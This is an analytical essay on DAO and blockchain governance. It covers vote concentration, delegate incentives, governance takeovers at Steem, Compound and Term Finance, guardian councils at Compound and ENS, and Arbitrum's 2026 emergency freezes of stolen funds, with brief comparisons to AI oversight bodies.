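Han, Lee and Li tested these predictions on 570 DAOs from July 2020 to September 2024. When a DAO's HHI was one standard deviation higher, deposits on its platform grew 3.9 percentage points less per week. This harm was smaller on larger platforms, and the relationship reversed only above an HHI of about 0.67. Trading difficulties helped only where the three largest voters cast less than half the votes, which makes sense because holders who already have a majority do not need to buy one.

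DAOs with staking grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week than those without. This effect is too large to last, since even 5.6 points a week would make a platform about seventeen times as large as an otherwise identical one after a year. Staking can raise deposits mechanically, because locked tokens may count as deposits, but the number of users also grew faster.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here. To get closer to a causal estimate, Han, Lee and Li used airdrops, in which a DAO spreads its votes by giving away tokens. They found similar results, but free tokens also attract users directly, regardless of how they affect the distribution of votes.

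*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* associates a kind of staking with faster growth. This is consistent with Pahari and colleagues, because growth and shared control are different outcomes. Curve pioneered that kind of staking, and one intermediary holds most of the votes in its DAO.

### What delegates are paid and whom they serve

On Cardano, a blockchain whose coin is called ada, holders can delegate their votes to representatives, who receive no direct pay for the time they spend studying proposals. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) warns that this favours people who have some other reason to take part, such as large holders of ada or employees of a company with a stake in the outcome. Representatives employed by such a company may put its interests ahead of the voters' interests.

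Paying delegates from common funds would reduce this dependence, but how the money is divided affects whether they study the proposals. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026) points out that each delegate must put in their own effort to study a proposal, while the pay may come out of a limited budget that all of them share. If everyone who votes gets an equal share, a delegate earns as much by guessing as by reading the proposal. Madhwal and colleagues add that badly designed pay can entrench the delegates who already have the most votes, or reward activity that is easy to count.

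Delegates answer to token holders mainly because holders can complain or take their votes back. Cardano does not penalize representatives for voting badly, but one who does not vote for about 100 days becomes inactive, and votes delegated to them stop counting towards decision thresholds. This helps prevent the unreachable quorums that Madhwal and colleagues found elsewhere, but it does not address representatives who vote regularly but carelessly.

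The threat of losing votes works on delegates only if token holders pay attention, and holders on Uniswap don't seem to react to individual decisions. Bongaerts and colleagues found no significant change in delegations while proposals were up for a vote. They compare choosing a delegate to appointing a long-term board member.

Delegates may also have little of their own money at risk. Leaving out Andreessen Horowitz's own wallet, the leading Uniswap voters in the study averaged about 1.4 million votes from other people but only about 440 they had delegated to themselves. Some may have owned more tokens in other wallets. If not, the main restraint in Han, Lee and Li's model, the fear of damaging one's own investment, hardly applies to them. A delegate could then be more dangerous than an owner with the same number of votes, though token holders can dismiss a delegate.

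The clearest suspected case of delegate capture on Uniswap involves Andreessen Horowitz. Bongaerts and colleagues estimate that delegates affiliated with the firm received roughly 2,700 to 3,500 times as many votes from others as unaffiliated delegates did. The ratio is so high partly because wallets in the sample typically had no votes from others on a given day. The firm took part in eleven binding votes, and an affiliate voted against it in only one. Affiliates also submitted 36 percent of the proposals that reached a binding vote. Bongaerts and colleagues see this as consistent with window dressing, where the firm appears to share power but keeps tight control.

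However, they report that other leading voters agreed with one another about as much. Proposals had to pass two votes before the binding one, so most controversial ones had probably already failed or changed. The voting record is therefore weak evidence of control. The firm may have chosen delegates who already shared its views, and many other voters may have shared them too.

The evidence for honest specialization has a similar flaw. Delegates who had submitted a proposal for a binding vote received about 100 times as many votes from others as those who had not. Part of this gap comes from Uniswap's rules, which at the time required anyone submitting such a proposal to control 2.5 million votes already, so the full gap can't be taken as a reward for competence.

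The most informative votes are those in which a sponsor would gain at the expense of other holders. An honest specialist should sometimes oppose the sponsor in such a vote and be able to do so without losing the sponsor's tokens. If delegates always give way, or if the sponsor removes those who don't, capture becomes much more likely. Before calling a particular vote manipulated, Madhwal and colleagues would also require evidence about that vote, such as a documented side payment or tokens borrowed just for it.

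Vote records will not reveal every kind of capture. A group that decides which proposals reach a vote can get its way without any vote looking unusual. Secret ballots would leave even less evidence. Fábrega and colleagues favour private voting because it frees people from pressure to follow influential members, but if delegates also voted in secret, their supporters would have no record to judge them by.

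### How far token votes resemble seats on an AI oversight body

The problem of expertise applies most directly to AI oversight. Members of an AI oversight body would have to judge technical questions that few people understand, and many of those people work for AI companies. If the body paid its experts badly, it might rely on staff whom the companies pay, much as Cardano relies on representatives with outside employers. Members could also form blocs that a list of seats doesn't show. A quorum would protect the body only if no single bloc could meet it.

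The turnout figures apply much less well to shared AI governance. They describe thousands of small holders who each have little influence and little reason to vote, whereas a council of twelve named members can expect nearly all of them to attend. A median Nakamoto coefficient of 2 also does not predict how concentrated control would be in a council where each member has one vote. It would be more relevant to a body that gave out votes in proportion to money or computing power.

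An outsider can also buy control of a DAO. A government or company could try to influence the members of an AI oversight body, but could not normally buy their seats on an open market. Such a body would therefore mostly not face the danger of bought control that staking, with its intermediaries, addresses.

The interests at stake also differ. Token holders mostly share an interest in the value of their token, and those who dislike a decision can sell. States that oversee AI together may be military rivals, and the people whom a dangerous system could harm may have no vote and no way to leave. Most DAO decisions are also fairly routine. Born and colleagues sorted 248 proposals by subject and found that about half concerned financial risk settings or which assets to accept, while only about 1 percent concerned the rules of governance.

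A DAO can often carry out its own decisions. On Uniswap, a proposal that wins a binding vote takes effect automatically after a two-day delay. An AI oversight body that votes to withdraw a model still needs the developer to comply or a government to force it to.

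## Votes taken by outsiders: Steem, Compound and Term Labs

When a winning vote takes effect automatically, open voting is a security risk in itself, because an outsider who can buy or borrow enough votes can win without hacking anything. Outsiders used open voting to take over the blockchain Steem in 2020, to win a disputed vote at the lending platform Compound in 2024, and to drain money from another lending platform, Term Finance, in 2026. In response, many of Steem's users left, and Compound's voters gave a small group the power to cancel proposals.

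### How Steem lost its elected operators

Steem stores the posts and votes of Steemit, a discussion site like Reddit that pays authors in Steem's own coin. Twenty elected operators run the network, and any 17 of them can change its rules or freeze an account. People who lock up coins can vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote carries the full weight of their coins.

*Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu et al., 2024) reconstructs the Steem takeover from the public record. In early 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought Steemit Inc., the company that had launched Steem. The purchase gave him the coins the company had created for itself before the network opened, about 20 percent of the supply. The company had promised never to vote with these coins, but Sun had not. Steem's operators therefore changed the software so that five accounts connected with the company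 could neither vote nor transfer coins.

The freeze was itself an emergency measure by a small group, and two differing accounts of it may both be accurate. One commenter quoted by DSHR's Blog (2020) explained it as "an attempt to prevent a hostile takeover of the network". In the *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, the operators who later took over complained that it had locked up about $13 million without notice or public discussion, based only on speculation about what Sun might do.

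On 2 March 2020, newcomers replaced all twenty operators within an hour and immediately lifted the freeze. Li and colleagues found that eight accounts, none of which had voted since 2016 and most of which had never voted, backed an identical list of candidates. Three were company accounts, which could not vote until the freeze ended. Three others belonged to the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which were holding coins for their customers. The exchanges' coins were therefore probably decisive. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described the exchanges as "voting with depositors' funds". Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes straight afterwards, and Poloniex did so about two and a half months later.

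To measure the effect, Li and colleagues credited each operator's work to the voters who had elected that operator. They then calculated the smallest number of voters who together accounted for more than half of the work, a measure similar to the Nakamoto coefficient. That number fell from 49 to 2 around the day of the takeover, too quickly to be ordinary drift. But Steem may have been less democratic before the takeover than 49 suggests. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) had warned that a few large shareholders might control the operators' seats.

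Li, Palanisamy and colleagues show in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* that Steem's voting rule made the takeover easier. Attackers need 17 of the 20 seats to change the rules, so defenders can stop them by holding four. Suppose the attackers have A coins and the defenders have D. Because each holder has 30 votes, the attackers can put A coins behind each of 17 candidates, and the defenders can put D behind each of four. The attackers win if A is at least as large as D.

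If each holder had only four votes, attackers with A coins would have to spread their votes over 17 candidates, giving each candidate an average of 4A/17 votes. Defenders with D coins could still put D votes behind each of their four candidates, so the attackers would need 4.25 (17/4) times as many coins. This assumes the defenders coordinate perfectly, but in practice more than half of Steem's voters voted for fewer than three candidates.

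In December 2021, operators on another blockchain, EOSIO, did block a similar transfer, stopping the founding company from passing the coins it had created for itself to another firm. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* attributes their success to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers. But those coins were only about 6 percent of the supply, so the threat was also much smaller than at Steem.

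### Why leaving worked, and what it cost

On 20 March 2020 the ousted operators launched Hive, a fork of Steem that kept its past records but left out the company's coins, the main source of Sun's voting power. The fork worked because the software and records were easy to copy and the people who knew how to run the network left together. Of the 27 leading operators on Hive, only two stopped working after the takeover. On Steem, only one of the twenty new operators had previous experience of running the network.

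By the measure that had fallen to 2, both networks stood at about 14 just before the split. Hive then rose to 29 and Steem fell to 5. A large gap remained a year later, and neither network returned to 49. The result depends partly on the measure. Li and colleagues also looked at how evenly power was spread among the hundred largest voters, and by that measure the two networks were at similar levels after about five months.

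Those who left also risked losing the coins they still had on Steem. CoinDesk (2020) reported that in May 2020 the new operators made a change, announced only a day earlier, that seized the coins of 64 accounts. A law firm representing the owners put the total at 23.6 million coins. In the announcement, the operators accused the owners of "actively contributing to the threat against the Steem blockchain". The operators had already frozen some accounts in response to the Hive split. They defended that freeze as fairer than the one their opponents had imposed in February or March, because they had given notice and were reacting to something that had actually happened. Both sides had now cited a threat to justify freezing their opponents' property.

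A fork protects a minority only if its members can take what they need with them. States that leave an AI oversight body could copy its rules, but to run a model they would also need its weights and data centres.

### Compound's disputed vote

At Compound, the challengers openly followed the rules. A pseudonymous investor, Humpy, and a group called the Golden Boys wanted the DAO to put part of its treasury into goldCOMP, an investment product they created. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* describes several connected accounts buying COMP, Compound's voting token, on the open market. After earlier attempts failed, the group submitted Proposal 289.

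The proposal, Compound's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), asked for 499,000 COMP, 5 percent of the treasury's COMP that was not earning interest, for one year. It promised that the group could invest or withdraw the tokens only with permission from Compound's voters, but the proposal itself included permission to invest. Haig's *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* reports that it passed on 28 July 2024 by 51.84 to 48.16 percent, and values the tokens at about $24 million.

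Whether this was an attack is debatable. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, Compound's security adviser, said it could be considered one if the group kept trying to take funds against the will of all the other delegates. But the group had bought its votes legitimately, and it won. The stronger reason for concern is that the tokens would have let Humpy influence later votes, according to estimates cited in Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product*. That seems plausible, because votes in the first half of 2024 drew an average of only 508,000 COMP, and the proposal would have handed over almost that many.

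The proposal passed, but the proposer agreed to cancel it and forgo the payment in return for a plan to share Compound's income with COMP holders. Holders who staked their tokens would receive 30 percent of existing and future reserves, according to blocmates' *Compound ‘Governance Attack’ Whale Agrees to Revoke Proposal* (2024). CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) reported that the DAO would control the new staking product. The bloc therefore gave up control of the treasury's tokens but won a financial concession that other holders could share. OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi* describes the episode as an attack that the firm prevented, and its warnings may have helped, but it was this bargain that stopped the payment.

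Compound also tried to raise turnout, which had fallen from about 28 percent of delegated votes in February to just over 20 percent by July. The DAO delegated 250,000 COMP to eight active participants. Average turnout then rose by 205,000 COMP to 713,000, according to *Renewing the Compound Governance Working Group (GWG)*, in which PGov, Doo_StableLab and AranaDigital asked voters to extend their own group's mandate. The increase is smaller than the 250,000 votes delegated, so those eight delegates could account for all of it. PGov and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme did not directly make the delegates more diverse.

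The other response was to appoint a guardian that can cancel proposals it considers malicious. Voters gave this power to the community multisig, a group that could already pause the platform in an emergency.

### Term Labs and the price of a thin vote

Term Finance pools deposits in vaults, which are programs that lend the money out. Its developer, Term Labs, let depositors vote to veto changes to a vault during a seven-day wait. According to Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface*, on 17 August 2026 an attacker reportedly spent about $951 on one vault's voting token, which bought close to 90 percent of the votes staked in the relevant pool.

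Six days later the attacker took about $8.5 million. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) puts this at 68 percent of all the money in Term's vaults. The money came from six vaults, so the attacker may have spent more than $951 in total.

Control was cheap because its price depends on how many votes other people use and hardly on how much money the votes govern. At the price the attacker reportedly paid, everyone else's staked votes in that pool were worth only about $106. Depositors had millions of dollars at risk but little reason to buy or stake votes while nothing seemed wrong.

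There was a similar gap at the lending platform Moonwell. The Block reports that in March 2026 somebody bought about $1,800 worth of its voting tokens and used them to back a proposal that put $1.08 million at risk. Attackers can also borrow votes. In 2022 an attacker took over the project Beanstalk with a flash loan, a loan taken out and repaid within a single transaction, and Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

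*Blockchain Governance* (2024) estimated what it would have cost to control the votes on past proposals on four platforms, assuming that nobody else changed their vote. This cost did not seem to rise over time. The estimates may understate the cost of a real attack, because buying many tokens can drive up their price and alert other voters.

Accounts differ on how the Term attack got past the seven-day wait. Sentora writes that the attacker used the purchased votes to pass proposals. defiprime's *Term Finance*, written a few hours after the theft, says that a change went through because nobody objected, and that its first instruction switched off the wait. Both accounts could be true if the votes also allowed the attacker to defeat any veto. BlockSec (2026) blames the design, because hardly anyone voted and no guardian could cancel the change.

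The Block's report, last updated in October, says that Term Labs had not explained why its protections failed. It doesn't mention any later change in who controls the vaults, so it is unclear whether the attack led the company to take powers away from depositors.

Just before the Term theft, Binance helped stop a suspicious proposal that threatened another DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million, according to *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026). Binance found the proposal less than 48 hours before it could take effect. The account of the rescue comes from Binance itself. The DAO had set a low threshold for submitting proposals, and its waiting period was useful because somebody was watching. Binance had also helped replace Steem's operators six years earlier. A DAO that counts on such help depends on an outsider that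 its voters did not choose and cannot dismiss.

### Do the guardians ever leave?

Low turnout makes attacks easier, and attacks give voters a reason to appoint guardians. A guardian then makes low turnout less dangerous, which may reduce the pressure to raise it. If turnout stays low for this reason, guardians should tend to stay too.

Compound's DAO had a guardian before 2024. Its first voting system, in 2020, included one who could cancel any proposal not yet carried out, according to OpenZeppelin (2020). PGov and colleagues therefore call the 2024 decision a "reinstatement". This time the guardian's power came with an expiry date, which voters have moved three times.

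| Compound proposal | Date submitted | Guardian's power expires |
|---|---|---|
| 304 | Second half of 2024 | 17 February 2025 |
| 423 | 26 March 2025 | 11 September 2025 |
| 478 | 14 September 2025 | 12 September 2026 |
| 538 | 13 February 2026 | 28 February 2030 |

The power lapsed twice, once for more than five weeks. The two proposals that restored it, both called *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025), mention no attack during the gaps. Seven months before the existing term was due to end, Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) asked for four years to ensure "uninterrupted protection", without giving a new attack as the reason. Voters approved it, so an emergency power that they had to review every six to twelve months became close to permanent.

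Who holds this power is also decided by fairly few people. *Renewing the Community Multisig* (cylon and PGov, 2025) reports that the multisig group removed two members and added one independent member and two security firms after talks with the Compound Foundation and among the existing members. Token holders then voted on a budget that paid seven members $1,500 a month each.

Another DAO, the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), tried harder to make its guardian temporary. In 2024 its treasury was so large relative to the number of active votes that buying control could return up to three times the cost. In *Security Council*, alextnetto.eth therefore proposed a council that could only cancel proposals and whose power anyone could end after two years. The fixed date mattered because a council taken over by an attacker could cancel every proposal to remove it. ENS was supposed to use the two years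 to get more holders to delegate their votes.

That did not solve the problem. avsa.eth's 2026 proposal, *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, stated that the threat "has not changed". This is evidence for the loop, but it does not prove that the council caused the low participation, because participation was already falling before the council existed. As long as an attack remains profitable, renewing a narrow power to cancel proposals may simply be sensible.

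The renewal nevertheless failed, for reasons that had little to do with whether ENS still needed a guardian. One council member had said he would veto a plan to strengthen the ENS Foundation unless it won wide support from delegates outside ENS Labs, the founders' company. In ENS DAO's forum debate *Renewal of the Security Council*, some participants called such a veto an abuse of emergency power, while others thought the council existed to stop this kind of plan.

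Nick Johnson, a co-founder of ENS who held about half of all delegated votes, then voted against the renewal. He said he supported having a council but not with those members, according to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council*. An ENS Labs executive drafted the framework for a replacement council. Johnson submitted the binding proposal to install it and won one of its eight seats.

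The new council has tighter limits in some respects. ENS (2026) explains that five members must now agree to cancel a proposal, up from four, and that they must follow a more detailed list of permitted reasons. The council's power expires in July 2028 unless voters extend it. But as one participant in the forum debate pointed out, a council offers little protection against the largest token holder if that holder can remove it.

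## Arbitrum's elected emergency council in 2026

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and relies on Ethereum to secure them. Its elected Security Council can replace any part of the network's software without delay, whereas the security council at ENS can only cancel proposals. In 2026 Arbitrum's council twice used this power to move stolen money out of an account linked to the theft. Both times it let token holders vote on whether to release the money.

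### Twelve members and nine signatures

Nine of the council's twelve members must sign before it can take emergency action. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* permits such action only in "a true security emergency". Its one example is a critical vulnerability that could seriously compromise the network. Afterwards the council must publish a report explaining and justifying what it did. Nine members can also approve routine upgrades without a vote, but these take effect only after a delay of about 18 days, which gives users time to withdraw their money.

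Holders of ARB, Arbitrum's voting token, elect six council members each year for two-year terms. If more than six people stand, each needs pledged votes worth at least 0.1 percent of all votable tokens. The Arbitrum Foundation, which has to comply with Cayman Islands law, then vets the candidates and removes those who fail. In the final round, votes cast in the first week count in full, and the weight of later votes falls steadily to zero over the next two weeks. This makes it harder for a large holder to swing the election at the last minute.

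Council members used to serve one-year terms. In 2025, Frisson, in *[CONSTITUTIONAL] AIP* proposed doubling the terms because elections every six months were tiring out voters and candidates. The proposal would also have let sitting members skip the nomination round, but that idea had the least support of the five proposed changes, and the current constitution has no such general rule. Longer terms make oligarchic drift easier, though this proposal was a response to election fatigue rather than to a security threat.

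Token holders cannot easily remove a member early. At least 10 percent of votable tokens must back the removal or abstain, and five-sixths of the votes cast must be in favour. Nine members can also expel a colleague and fill the seat themselves until its next election, so any nine can replace the other three. Token holders can abolish the council or its emergency powers by amending the constitution, but this typically takes at least 42 days. A council that wanted to stay in power could in principle change the voting software before the amendment took effect.

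### Why nine signatures and not seven

Arbitrum had two shared wallets. Until 2024, one could make delayed upgrades with seven signatures, and the other could act at once with nine. The second was supposed to stop a malicious upgrade by the first, but both had the same twelve members. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) explains that if seven of them colluded, the remaining five would be too few to intervene. L2BEAT, an organization that rates networks like Arbitrum, had tightened its requirements, and Arbitrum stood to lose its rating. Token holders raised the lower threshold to nine, with 188.6 million votes in favour and about 77,000 against.

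Raising the threshold makes a council harder to capture, but it also makes the council easier to paralyse. Suppose each member independently has a 0.2 chance of being compromised, for instance through a bribe or a stolen key. The chance that at least m of the twelve are compromised is the sum of C(12, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹²⁻ᵏ for k from m to 12, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from twelve.

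The same formula gives the chance of deadlock if each member is absent with probability 0.2. The council cannot collect seven signatures if six or more members are absent, or nine if four or more are absent.

The table also gives results for a council whose members work for four employers, three at each. The three members at each employer are compromised together, or absent together, with probability 0.2.

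| Signatures needed | Capture, independent members | Deadlock, independent members | Capture, four employers | Deadlock, four employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 0.39% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 18% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.006% | 21% | 2.7% | 18% |

If members are independent, raising the threshold from seven signatures to nine makes capture about 63 times less likely and deadlock about 11 times more likely. The deadlock figure depends heavily on how easy the members are to reach. If each member has a 5 percent chance of being absent, a council that needs nine signatures is deadlocked about 0.2 percent of the time. A deadlock may also do little harm if the missing members can be reached within a few hours.

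With four employers, the higher threshold adds no protection, because two employers control six members, too few for either threshold, and three control nine, enough for both. The chance that at least three of the four are compromised is 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴, or 2.7 percent, more than 400 times the figure for nine independent signatures.

Such a council would comply with Arbitrum's constitution, which recommends that no more than three members be associated with the same entity. The recommendation keeps a single employer from blocking a decision, because nine other members remain, but it offers much less protection when several employers face the same pressure.

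A single government could put pressure on the whole council at once. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that one government can force at least nine members to sign, and that otherwise the members are independent as before. The chance of capture is then about 1.4 percent if seven signatures are required and 1.0 percent if nine are. Raising the threshold further would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the government. The same would be true of a council that guards an AI model's weights if most of its members live in one country.

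Arbitrum tries to reduce such risks. *Security Council Members*, a list of duties on its forum, calls for members to be spread across regions, time zones and organizations. But the Foundation vets every candidate, and members may rely on the same people to prepare the transactions they sign. If those people made a mistake or were hacked, all twelve members could be misled at once unless they checked the transaction themselves.

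### The freeze of April 2026

On 18 April 2026, an attacker stole about $292 million worth of rsETH, a token backed by ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), from KelpDAO. The theft involved KelpDAO's bridge, software that moves tokens between blockchains. The bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm messages, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). LayerZero, whose technology the bridge used, called this a single point of failure. KelpDAO replied that the single-verifier setup was LayerZero's default.

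About a quarter of the value ended up as 30,766 ETH in an account on Arbitrum. Normally, only someone with an account's private key, a secret code, can move money out of it. The council didn't have the key. Its own account of the operation, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains how it managed without one:

1. It temporarily changed the program on Ethereum that passes transactions to Arbitrum, adding a function that could send a transaction in another account's name.
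2. It used this function to send the ETH from the attacker's account to a new address.
3. It restored the original program.

All three steps took place as a single operation, so nobody else could use the new function in between.

The council froze the stolen ETH at 11:26 p.m. Eastern Time on 20 April, as reported in Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026). The council's own post gives the same time on 21 April, but The Block had already reported the freeze at 12:26 a.m. on 21 April. The post probably combined the Eastern hour with the date in Universal Time, which was already 21 April.

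The council acted about two days after the theft, which is slow for this kind of body. *Legitimate Overrides*, a study of how crypto projects respond to attacks, found a median containment time of about 90 minutes for elected councils and similar bodies, 30 minutes for small groups of key holders, and days for token votes. But a constitutional vote on Arbitrum would have taken weeks, and by then the money might well have been gone. Within hours of the freeze, the attacker tried to move and disguise the rest of the stolen funds, according to index.vn's *Arbitrum's $71M ETH Freeze Following KelpDAO Hack Reignites Crypto Decentralization Debate*.

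Part of the delay was deliberate. Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of Offchain Labs, which developed Arbitrum, said the default had been to do nothing until someone found a way to move the money without affecting other users. Griff Green, a member of the council, described "countless hours" of technical, practical, ethical and political debate. index.vn's *Arbitrum Acts Fast $71M in Ether Locked After Kelp Security Breach* (2026) quotes a post in which he justified the decision to act with the saying that evil triumphs when good men do nothing.

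Traders Union reports that nine of the twelve members voted in favour, exactly the number required. The other three may have objected, or the council may have stopped collecting signatures once it had enough. If all three did object, one more objection would have prevented the freeze. Under the old threshold for delayed upgrades, seven votes would have been enough.

Arbitrum said in its public statement that the council had acted "with input from law enforcement as to the exploiter's identity". It did not name the agency or say whether anyone had asked for the freeze. This makes the council's independence harder to judge, because a request from a powerful government may be hard to refuse, whereas telling members who held the money leaves the decision with them.

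### Did the theft count as an emergency?

The constitution's example of an emergency is a flaw that threatens the network, but Arbitrum was working as intended. The thief had exploited another project's bridge and kept some of the proceeds on Arbitrum. The words "such as" before the example leave room for other emergencies, and a large theft by a hostile state could reasonably be one. In its post, the council describes the technical steps but doesn't argue that the theft was an emergency. The law firm Travers Smith, in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, calls the decision surprising and perhaps controversial.

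Most people who replied to the council's post supported the freeze, but several wanted written limits. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any account, and asked what would stop it from doing so for other purposes. Another participant asked for a policy on what justifies bypassing a vote and who may request it. A third thought the arrangement was already sound, because the council had taken a narrow action and left the release to the DAO. That is a good defence of the council's conduct in April, but it does not limit what nine members could do in a future emergency.

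Patrick McCorry, head of research at the Arbitrum Foundation, argued that the council's powers had always been public and that token holders elect its members. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that somebody had secretly seized control. But the threat led the council to use an existing formal power for a new purpose, and voters who had elected people to fix software may not have expected them to decide whose money to take.

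A participant in another forum thread, *Security Council Emergency Action*, saw three options for Arbitrum. It could abolish emergency powers and be unable to respond to thefts, keep them vague and face repeated disputes over legitimacy, or define them explicitly. In *The Bounded Authority Problem*, jemhs lists features such a definition might include, such as enumerated powers, a standard of evidence and an expiry date. A standard of evidence seems especially useful because the council can correct a software fix later, but someone whose money it has wrongly frozen may have to wait for strangers to vote on returning it.

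### Who can release frozen money?

The council can freeze money, but the voters decide who receives it. Freezing has to be quick, and the money can then stay untouched while people argue about it. Paying it out is much harder to undo, so it makes sense to decide that more slowly and with more people. The division also makes freezing less tempting, because council members can't choose where the frozen money goes.

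However, the division depends on the council's restraint. Releasing the money requires the same temporary change to the software as freezing it, and nine members can still make that change at any time. They promised to wait for a vote, but no technical control enforces that promise.

On 25 April, *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* (Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues, 2026) asked the DAO to release the money to a joint effort to compensate victims. Voters quickly supported the request in a preliminary vote that ended in early May. According to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026), 90.96 percent of the votes were in favour and around 9 percent were abstentions.

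By then, people with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea had claimed the money. A law firm acting for them served a restraining notice on Arbitrum DAO on 1 May. The judgments listed in the notice total about $877 million before interest, more than twelve times the value of the frozen ETH. LayerZero's preliminary findings had linked the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and the firm argued that the attribution to Lazarus made the ETH North Korean property. The attacker's suspected identity had also influenced the council's decision.

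Aave LLC, a US company belonging to Aave Labs, asked a New York court to lift the notice. It made the opposing argument that a thief never owns what they steal, so the ETH still belonged to the victims. On 8 May the court allowed a vote to transfer the ETH to Aave LLC, but the restraint would still apply to the ETH after the transfer. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* describes this decision as procedural because it left the dispute over ownership open.

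The court's involvement changed who would hold the money. The original plan was a shared wallet with four signers, one each from Aave, KelpDAO and two other organizations, and three of the four signatures would be needed. The amended *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), posted on 11 May, replaced it with a wallet controlled by Aave LLC alone, citing the court order and administrative convenience. Aave LLC would have custody of the ETH, not ownership, and would need the court's permission to use it. One participant objected that a single company would be much easier to control and sue.

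L2BEAT's governance team, which voted for the amended plan, wrote in the later discussion of the *[Constitutional] AIP* that the court had not compelled the DAO to do anything. Voters could indeed have rejected the plan and left the ETH where it was. But the order protected them only if the ETH went to Aave LLC, and sending it to the shared wallet could have put them in contempt of court.

Delegates also worried about their own liability. Some wanted the same legal protection as the Foundation and the council, and one abstained from the preliminary vote because of the legal risk. Sharing a decision among many people can therefore expose less protected people to legal risk, which may discourage them from voting.

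The public vote let outsiders check the details. One delegate noticed that the transaction would move 0.05 ETH less than the proposal stated. Another explained that the difference, worth about a hundred dollars, would pay the transaction fee. Outsiders could not inspect the freeze before it happened.

On 13 May the judge in the ownership dispute postponed the next hearing and asked both sides for further arguments on several legal questions, according to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave's Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026). With ownership still in dispute, a vote for the transfer would not have been enough to pay the victims.

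### The Binance theft and the second freeze

The council used its emergency power again in May, for the more conventional purpose of fixing a flaw. The fix protected the voters' own authority, because the flaw would have let anyone stop the DAO from carrying out constitutional proposals. The post about the fix, also called *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains the flaw and includes a timeline, in which the council acted about 66 hours after learning of the problem. No funds were at risk, and any attack would have had to wait seven days in a queue.

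The second freeze followed a $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026. The council moved 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB, together worth about $30 million, out of an account linked to the theft. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) describes the same method as in April. Reports again differ on the date because the freeze happened at 8:08 a.m. on 30 October in Hong Kong, when it was still the evening of 29 October in New York.

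Arbitrum did not add criteria for freezing money to its constitution in the six months between the two freezes. In late November 2026, the constitution still contained only the general clause about a true security emergency. One delegate in the May vote had called for a standing policy on frozen assets, and *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) raised the question of the council's powers again after the second freeze. The first freeze had set a precedent, but no one had turned it into a written rule. Such a rule might have allowed the second freeze anyway, but it would have given voters a standard for judging it.

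On 5 November Binance asked the DAO to return the money, in a proposal called "Constitutional AIP: Approve Release of Frozen ETH and ARB". It expected the process to take about 49 days. According to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), three Binance companies promised to cover, without limit, any losses that the Foundation, Offchain Labs and council members might suffer as a result. The promise did not cover delegates, some of whom had asked for such protection in May.

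Binance needed the money less urgently than KelpDAO's victims did. It had used its insurance fund and its own money to cover users' losses, and wanted the frozen assets to reimburse itself. Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* that the exchange had lifted its freeze on withdrawals by 27 November. Voters could therefore have taken time to agree on criteria before releasing the money, with less risk of prolonging hardship for ordinary users.

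The returned ARB could also affect later votes. If Binance kept the 74.6 million tokens and delegated them, they would supply about half of the 150 million votes this vote needed for a quorum. Binance has said it would use the assets to cover users' losses, which may mean selling them. But exchanges helped decide the takeover of Steem by voting with their customers' coins, so the DAO had reason to ask for a promise not to vote with these tokens.

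In this case too, a court intervened, granting Binance a worldwide freezing order in November. The court belongs to Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own legal system. At a hearing on 1 December, Binance's lawyer said that the company had reached an agreement in principle with the Arbitrum Foundation and would file a formal consent order that day, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). The judge approved terms that require Binance to keep returned assets separate from its own until their ownership is settled or the court decides otherwise.

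The agreement complicates the DAO's vote. The Foundation can make promises to a court, but token holders still have to approve the transfer. If they refused, the court might pressure the Foundation or individual council members, nine of whom could move the money by signing together. The vote would then block the transfer only if those members were willing to resist.

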